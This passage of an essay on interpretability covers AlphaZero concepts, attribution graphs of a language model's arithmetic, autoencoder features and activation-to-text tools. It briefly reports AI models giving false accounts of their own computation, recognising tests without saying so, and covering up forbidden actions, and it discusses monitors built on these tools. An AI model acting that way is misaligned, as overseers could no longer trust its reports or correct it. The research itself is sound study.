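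The results for later layers don't establish alien thinking either. Two of the three probes read only the internal numbers at the place where the network represents its move, so they could miss information about outposts elsewhere in the layer. The third probe reads the whole layer, but it scored lower than the others on every concept. Since its input includes everything the others receive, its low scores must come partly from the difficulty of training it. A network that has nearly settled on a move may also no longer need information about outposts. The low scores show that six human concepts have become hard to read, but nobody has identified an unfamiliar concept that replaced them.

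### A path from old concepts to new ones

Still, the grandmaster study makes it plausible that AlphaZero wins partly by using concepts people lacked. This is a problem for the background-knowledge condition, because if an explanation may use only established concepts, nobody can explain a program's play where it exceeds human knowledge. For example, people could explain why AlphaZero avoids losing its queen for nothing, but not why it beats world champions.

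That conclusion follows only from a very strict form of reading 4, on which an explanation uses concepts its audience already has. The strict form would also have ruled out explanations in terms of molecules or genes when those concepts were new. De Regt requires understanding to link a phenomenon to accepted knowledge, and a new concept can be linked to that knowledge. On this reply, the condition requires a way to get from what people know to what they don't, and teaching can provide one.

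A teacher can define an outpost in terms of squares, pawns and attacks, which a beginner already understands, and then explain that a knight there is strong because the opponent can't easily chase it away. The beginner then has a new concept and can recognise it in new positions and work out what follows from it.

The grandmasters got only part of this. They saw examples with solutions, and some became better at finding the moves, but nobody gave them a definition or a general reason why the plans worked. In Beisbart's terms, they may have gained some ability to draw inferences without an explanation to draw them from. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person has grasped a "superhuman chess concept" by asking them to predict its value in new positions. This is a better test than finding the best move, which a player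 might do for other reasons. But someone could pass it by intuition alone, so passing doesn't show that they have an explanation.

Schut and colleagues drew a graph of how the concepts they found relate to human ones. The concept behind the bishop puzzle was linked to "space", meaning control of territory, and to recapturing pieces. The links reflect how strongly and how often concepts go together, so they suggest where an explanation might start but don't give reasons.

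Teaching meets the background-knowledge condition when learners can connect the new concept to things they already accept and use that connection to reason. Examples alone may be enough to improve someone's play, but they don't meet the condition. Even a full lesson would explain something about chess without showing that AlphaZero chose a move because of the concept. To show that, researchers would also have to change the numbers in the network that correspond to the concept and see whether AlphaZero's choice changed.

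### Concepts that nobody could learn

This reply fails if there are concepts that people could never learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people lack but could learn with effort from alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but cannot be translated into human terms. They conjecture that few or no important alien concepts exist. The strong version of their principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people could understand everything important for an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version holds this for most of the system's behaviour. They offer no argument for either version.

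One argument for the conjecture that an intelligence can understand any other of a comparable kind is an analogy with computers, any of which can imitate any other given enough time and memory. But a patient person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in AlphaZero's network and reproduce its moves without learning why they were good. Imitating a system is therefore not enough for understanding it, so the analogy gives the conjecture little support.

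A network has far more possible properties than people could ever describe, but most are arbitrary groupings of its states that it never uses. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of properties as an argument on the other side. A network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ possible properties, because a property can include or exclude each state, so even 300 states would give about 10⁹⁰. There are just as many ways to sort 300 stones, and geologists can still describe stones. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties are arbitrary, and leave it to experiments to determine whether networks use any that people can't describe.

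They are more convincing about why researchers might have missed such concepts. Probes need human labels, and people usually judge methods that start without labels by whether the results make sense to them. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that earlier researchers used sparse autoencoders on chess networks to recover information such as piece locations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, finds that researchers have hardly explored concepts that a model relies on but that don't fit human categories.

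The AlphaZero study doesn't show how common alien concepts are, because its method discarded anything the student network failed to learn. The discarded 97.6% presumably included many accidents of fitting, and might also have included alien concepts. The student's success doesn't guarantee that people can learn the remaining concepts either, since the student was an earlier AlphaZero with the same design. The five concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve could be alien, but a much simpler explanation is that the grandmasters had only four examples and limited time.

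Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for an internal structure with three properties:

- Researchers can find it reliably.
- Changing it changes what the network does.
- Attempts to describe it in human terms give weak or unstable results.

Experiments can establish the first two properties, but the third depends on who has tried and how. Networks that multiply looked messy until researchers listed the numbers in an order that number theorists had long known. Before then, the frequencies in these networks would have met this standard fairly well. A structure with all three properties is a candidate for an alien concept, but it might only need a better description.

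A stronger test would be to try teaching people the candidate concept. Researchers could show one group of strong players its prototypes, a second group equally instructive AlphaZero positions chosen at random, and a third group nothing. All three would then predict how strongly the structure responds to new positions. If the first group did clearly better, people could learn at least part of the concept. If it did no better, the researchers could try definitions, longer courses, computer aids and other teachers. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence that people can't learn the concept if other kinds of network learned it easily from the same examples, because this would show that the examples contained enough information.

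Even then, the evidence would better support the claim that nobody has learned the concept yet than the claim that nobody could. People can always name a structure by its location in the network and describe it by its weights, so a concept is untranslatable only if it has no description short enough for a person to reason with. Failed lessons can't prove that no such description exists, though one successful lesson would show that the concept was translatable.

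If every attempt to teach people a chess program's concept failed, supporters of the background-knowledge condition would have to say that people have no explanation of the moves that depend on it. On a causal account, the moves would have an explanation that nobody could understand. That explanation would be no more useful to a grandmaster preparing for a match than no explanation at all.

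## Language models described in ordinary words

Schut and colleagues had to teach AlphaZero's concepts through examples because the concepts had no names. Researchers who study language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, can name almost any feature they find, but they have difficulty knowing whether the name is right.

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, like those for proteins. There can be millions of them, too many for people to read through, so researchers have other language models write the labels:

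1. They run the network on a large body of text and collect passages that activate a feature.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of watermelon".
3. Another language model receives the description and some new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
4. The label's score depends on how good those predictions are.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes open-source software for this work and introduces five new ways to score a label.

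Biologists can compare a protein feature with entries in the Swiss-Prot database, but no similar database records what every passage of English is about. Researchers rely instead on the labelling model's general knowledge of language. A label consists of words its readers already know, so it meets the background-knowledge condition on reading 4 almost automatically.

A label based on the strongest examples can miss part of what a feature or unit does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that even a language model's own units can have short, accurate descriptions if researchers also look at the computation around them. One unit they describe responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, so someone who read only typical examples would probably call it the Colorado unit.

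### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement network with 30 million features to imitate the layers that process each word separately. For a given prompt, they calculated how much the active features contributed to one another and to the output, dropped the weak contributions, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, includes error nodes for whatever the replacement network failed to reproduce.

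One graph shows how the model completes "36+59=". To label the features involved, the researchers recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These labels are better supported than most because they are based on the sums that leave a feature inactive as well as those that activate it.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Another group estimates the sum. A feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates one for "the sum is near 92". The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough". For example, the estimate is labelled "near 92", although 36 and 60 make 96.

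Much of this connects to what people already know. The last-digit features amount to part of the addition table that children memorise, and people often estimate a sum by rounding. Schools don't teach anyone to combine the two in this way, but simple arithmetic explains why it works. Let s be the true sum, e the estimate and r the last digit. Then s is the only number that meets both of these conditions, provided that the estimate is off by less than 5:

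s ends in r, and |s − e| < 5

Two different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so they can't both be within 5 of the estimate. This also suggests that when the estimate is too far off, the model should give an answer with the right last digit that is wrong by a multiple of 10.

Other parts of the account have no such connection. It doesn't explain why the estimate is accurate enough or why training produced this division of labour. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show what determines which earlier words the model uses. In another example, which asks for the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to depend on attention and so doesn't appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

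### A familiar explanation that is false

The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation in this longer conversation and found the same features for last digits and estimates as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to do sums by a separate process.

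The false explanation is better connected to background knowledge than the true one. Everyone who went to school knows the method, and it gives the right answer for any sum. This leads to the main objection to the background-knowledge condition. People readily accept explanations that match what they believe, so requiring a match may favor plausible explanations over faithful ones.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say that describing parts of a model in familiar words can lead to confirmation bias. Their example is a unit that OpenAI researchers called a "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because its activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the unit probably differs systematically from the human idea of sentiment, and that the familiar name makes people more likely to overlook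 the differences.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three studies of explanations that seemed right but were misleading, a problem researchers call an interpretability illusion. In one of them, from 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit in BERT, an early language model, could appear to stand for one idea in one collection of sentences and a different idea in another. Someone who had read only one of the collections would have found the explanation based on it convincing.

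Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for features that stay inactive on text that should activate them. Suppose a feature activates only on harmful requests but fails to activate on most of them. Its examples would all fit the label "harmful requests", yet researchers who studied it would learn about a much narrower set of requests than the label describes.

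For each feature, a language model was given 15 passages that activated the feature and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The language model wasn't given a label for the feature, so a bad label can't be the cause of a low score.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the passages were fair, people compared 62 passages that had not activated a feature, and others that had, with the original examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had not activated the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, and 83% of those that had.

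Only about 6% of the features that looked interpretable failed to respond to more than half of the passages, so a good interpretability score is usually a fair sign that a feature is reliable. But the sample favoured simple features. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and discarded nearly 8,000 because they were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that features in larger autoencoders were less sensitive on average, although earlier research had found such features easier to interpret. Researchers who choose an autoencoder for its interpretable features could therefore end up with less reliable features.

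One known cause is that autoencoders learn to keep few features active at once. If a feature for algebra is active, a broader feature for mathematics may stay off, even though the text is plainly mathematical. Labels can make the problem worse. When Tian and colleagues gave the writing model automatic labels in early trials, its passages activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

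### What a causal test adds

A supporter of the background-knowledge condition can reply that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Beisbart, for instance, also requires an explanation to be correct. For a network, the best evidence of correctness comes from causal tests, like those on the small arithmetic networks.

Lindsey and colleagues ran such a test on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels before the experiment, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the result. If the Texas features had stood for cattle or oil, the swap probably wouldn't have produced the capital of California.

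Researchers tested the addition features on a list of academic citations. The model predicted that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active because 1995 is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The result supports the label but doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. A better test would insert a feature for 1 + 2 while the model was adding 36 and 59. The answer would be 83 if the model carried, because 1 + 2 doesn't produce a carry, and 93 if it combined the last digit with an estimate near 92.

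Causal tests can also mislead. In these experiments, the researchers held parts of the network fixed, which guarantees that some of the internal effects agree with the graph. They therefore put most trust in changes to the model's final output, but those can mislead too. In another study that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a chosen direction in a network's activity may alter the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

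A causal test cannot replace the label either. An engineer who knew only that swapping two numbered features changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998 could not predict what the same swap would do to another sum. The labels "6 plus 9" and "9 plus 9" would make that prediction possible.

### Reused components and unification

Even with a label and a successful test, researchers can still have thousands of separate explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four methods on how well they take account of explanatory virtues, and all four did poorly on unification. Clustering, the simplest of them, sorts inputs into groups and treats a typical member of each group as a stand-in for the rest. Wu and colleagues used another of the four, compact proofs, for networks that combine reorderings of cards.

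| Method | Causal steps | Unification | General laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Sparse autoencoders | Moderate | Poor | Poor |
| Circuits | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Compact proofs | Good | Poor | Moderate |

A method rates poorly on unification if it gives a single explanation of many observations no more credit than a list of separate explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that most methods don't try to explain many things with the same building blocks. Researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, and an explanation gets no extra credit if two related tasks share a component. There are also few general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

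The rating for sparse autoencoders seems too harsh, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an autoencoder uses one dictionary of features for all the activity in a layer, and their own scheme rates a method with limited potential to unify as moderate. Their other criticisms are stronger. Some features have little effect on the network's output, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Both problems make it easy to adjust an explanation after the fact. An autoencoder that minimises the length of the whole description, instead of the number of active features, gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

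Compact proofs are judged on accuracy and brevity, usually for one network and one task, which probably explains their low rating. But the method can still support a unifying explanation, as it did for Wu and colleagues, even though unification isn't one of its criteria.

The best evidence that language models contain something to unify is that they reuse components. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it a more likely prediction. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models use these heads for many tasks, and accept that the heads help give those tasks a shared explanation.

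In another example, Lindsey and colleagues found the addition feature for 6 plus 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation ended, and in a table of business costs. They also compared the features that paragraphs activate in English, French and Chinese. Translations of the same paragraph shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had more features in common across languages than a smaller model did.

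In Kitcher's terms, the last-digit step is an argument pattern with blanks for two digits, and it yields conclusions about citations, tables and school sums. It is also fairly stringent, because only digits fit the blanks. But it covers only one step of each task. Before the model uses the feature on a citation, it has to pick out the volume number and the journal's founding date and treat them as numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future research.

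Reused components show that Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ratings are low because of what researchers have looked for, not because there is nothing to find. These components don't yet provide a unified account of a language model. Evidence that different models share components is mixed, as it was for the small networks that do arithmetic.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues draw a different lesson from confirmation bias. They argue that machines' concepts differ from people's, and that progress depends on inventing new words for the machines' concepts. Calling the 2017 unit "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that they still have to find out what it responds to. People could also use new words to convey human concepts to machines.

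To make such a word, they add it to a language model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word in the model. They then collect prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one, and train only the embedding:

choose E to minimise the average of L(prompt, preferred response, rejected response)

Here E is the embedding, and the loss L is lower when the model favours the preferred response. The rest of the model doesn't change, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

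Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words for a Gemma model. One replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words". On the new instructions they tested, Gemma never met the length requirements with "ensure" but met them much more often with the trained word.

Researchers trained another new word as a request for variety, using varied answers to ordinary requests. Without the word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when told to guess a number from 1 to 9. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. With the word, Gemma's guesses were much more diverse.

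The remaining word was meant to describe responses that Gemma rates as good. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then used the word to ask for responses that were "extremely" good or "extremely not" good. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to the responses requested as good and 3.2 to those requested as bad. When asked for a good tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote effusive prose, and when asked for a bad one, it refused to supply dangerous recipes.

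The words for length and variety show that people can convey a familiar concept to a machine more precisely. Only the word for Gemma's idea of "good" concerns a machine's concept. People learned from it that Gemma scores rich language highly and refusals low, which is easy to say in ordinary English. The gap of 0.6 points is modest, and a comparison with the ordinary word "good" would show how much the new word adds.

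Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might be possible for any concept, but they object that it would be unwieldy, like having to describe a house every time one mentioned it. That is a good reason to coin words, but a weaker claim than their title suggests. They also say that a new word should refer to something just beyond what people already understand. This is close to the reply that the background-knowledge condition requires a path from old concepts to new ones.

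Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't make an explanation faithful. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful. Their approach can also lead people to overestimate what machines have learned. They suggest that when maps of important pixels look the same for trained and untrained networks, the maps may show something that people can't comprehend. An untrained network hasn't learned any concepts, so a faulty mapping method is a much more likely explanation.

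*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* builds on the idea of new words and proposes that people learn a model's concepts by talking to it, as they would to a teacher. It accepts that this would be less complete than inspecting the model and less suitable if the model might be deceptive. The example of adding 36 and 59 shows that a model can also describe itself falsely without any sign of deception. To help detect such errors, researchers could follow one of the paper's suggestions, which is to change the model's internal activity during the conversation and check whether its explanations fit the results.

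### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025, from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems.

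According to Lindsey, newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey adds that models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

Translating a language model's internal activity into text is becoming easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Anthropic explains that researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate, so during training a description counts as good if the rebuilt numbers are close to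 the originals.

This is a demanding test of how much information the text carries, but it doesn't require the text to be true. If one copy always wrote "Paris" for activity about London, and the other always turned "Paris" back into that activity, they would score perfectly while misleading readers. Both copies start with the original model's command of English, which makes such a code less likely, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

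They therefore supported their main findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. For example, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so in its replies. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods.

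A simpler tool reads out words for the concepts present in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that ignores groups of activity that produce poor readouts and filters out spurious words. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did. But filtering could bring back the problem of plausibility if researchers discarded words merely because they looked out of place.

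Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models already use tools that translate the models' activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful without explaining the model's behaviour. If the words "this is a test" appear whenever a model treats a situation as a test, engineers can act on them. But someone investigating why a model covered up a forbidden action needs an accurate description of the model's state and evidence that this state led to the cover-up.
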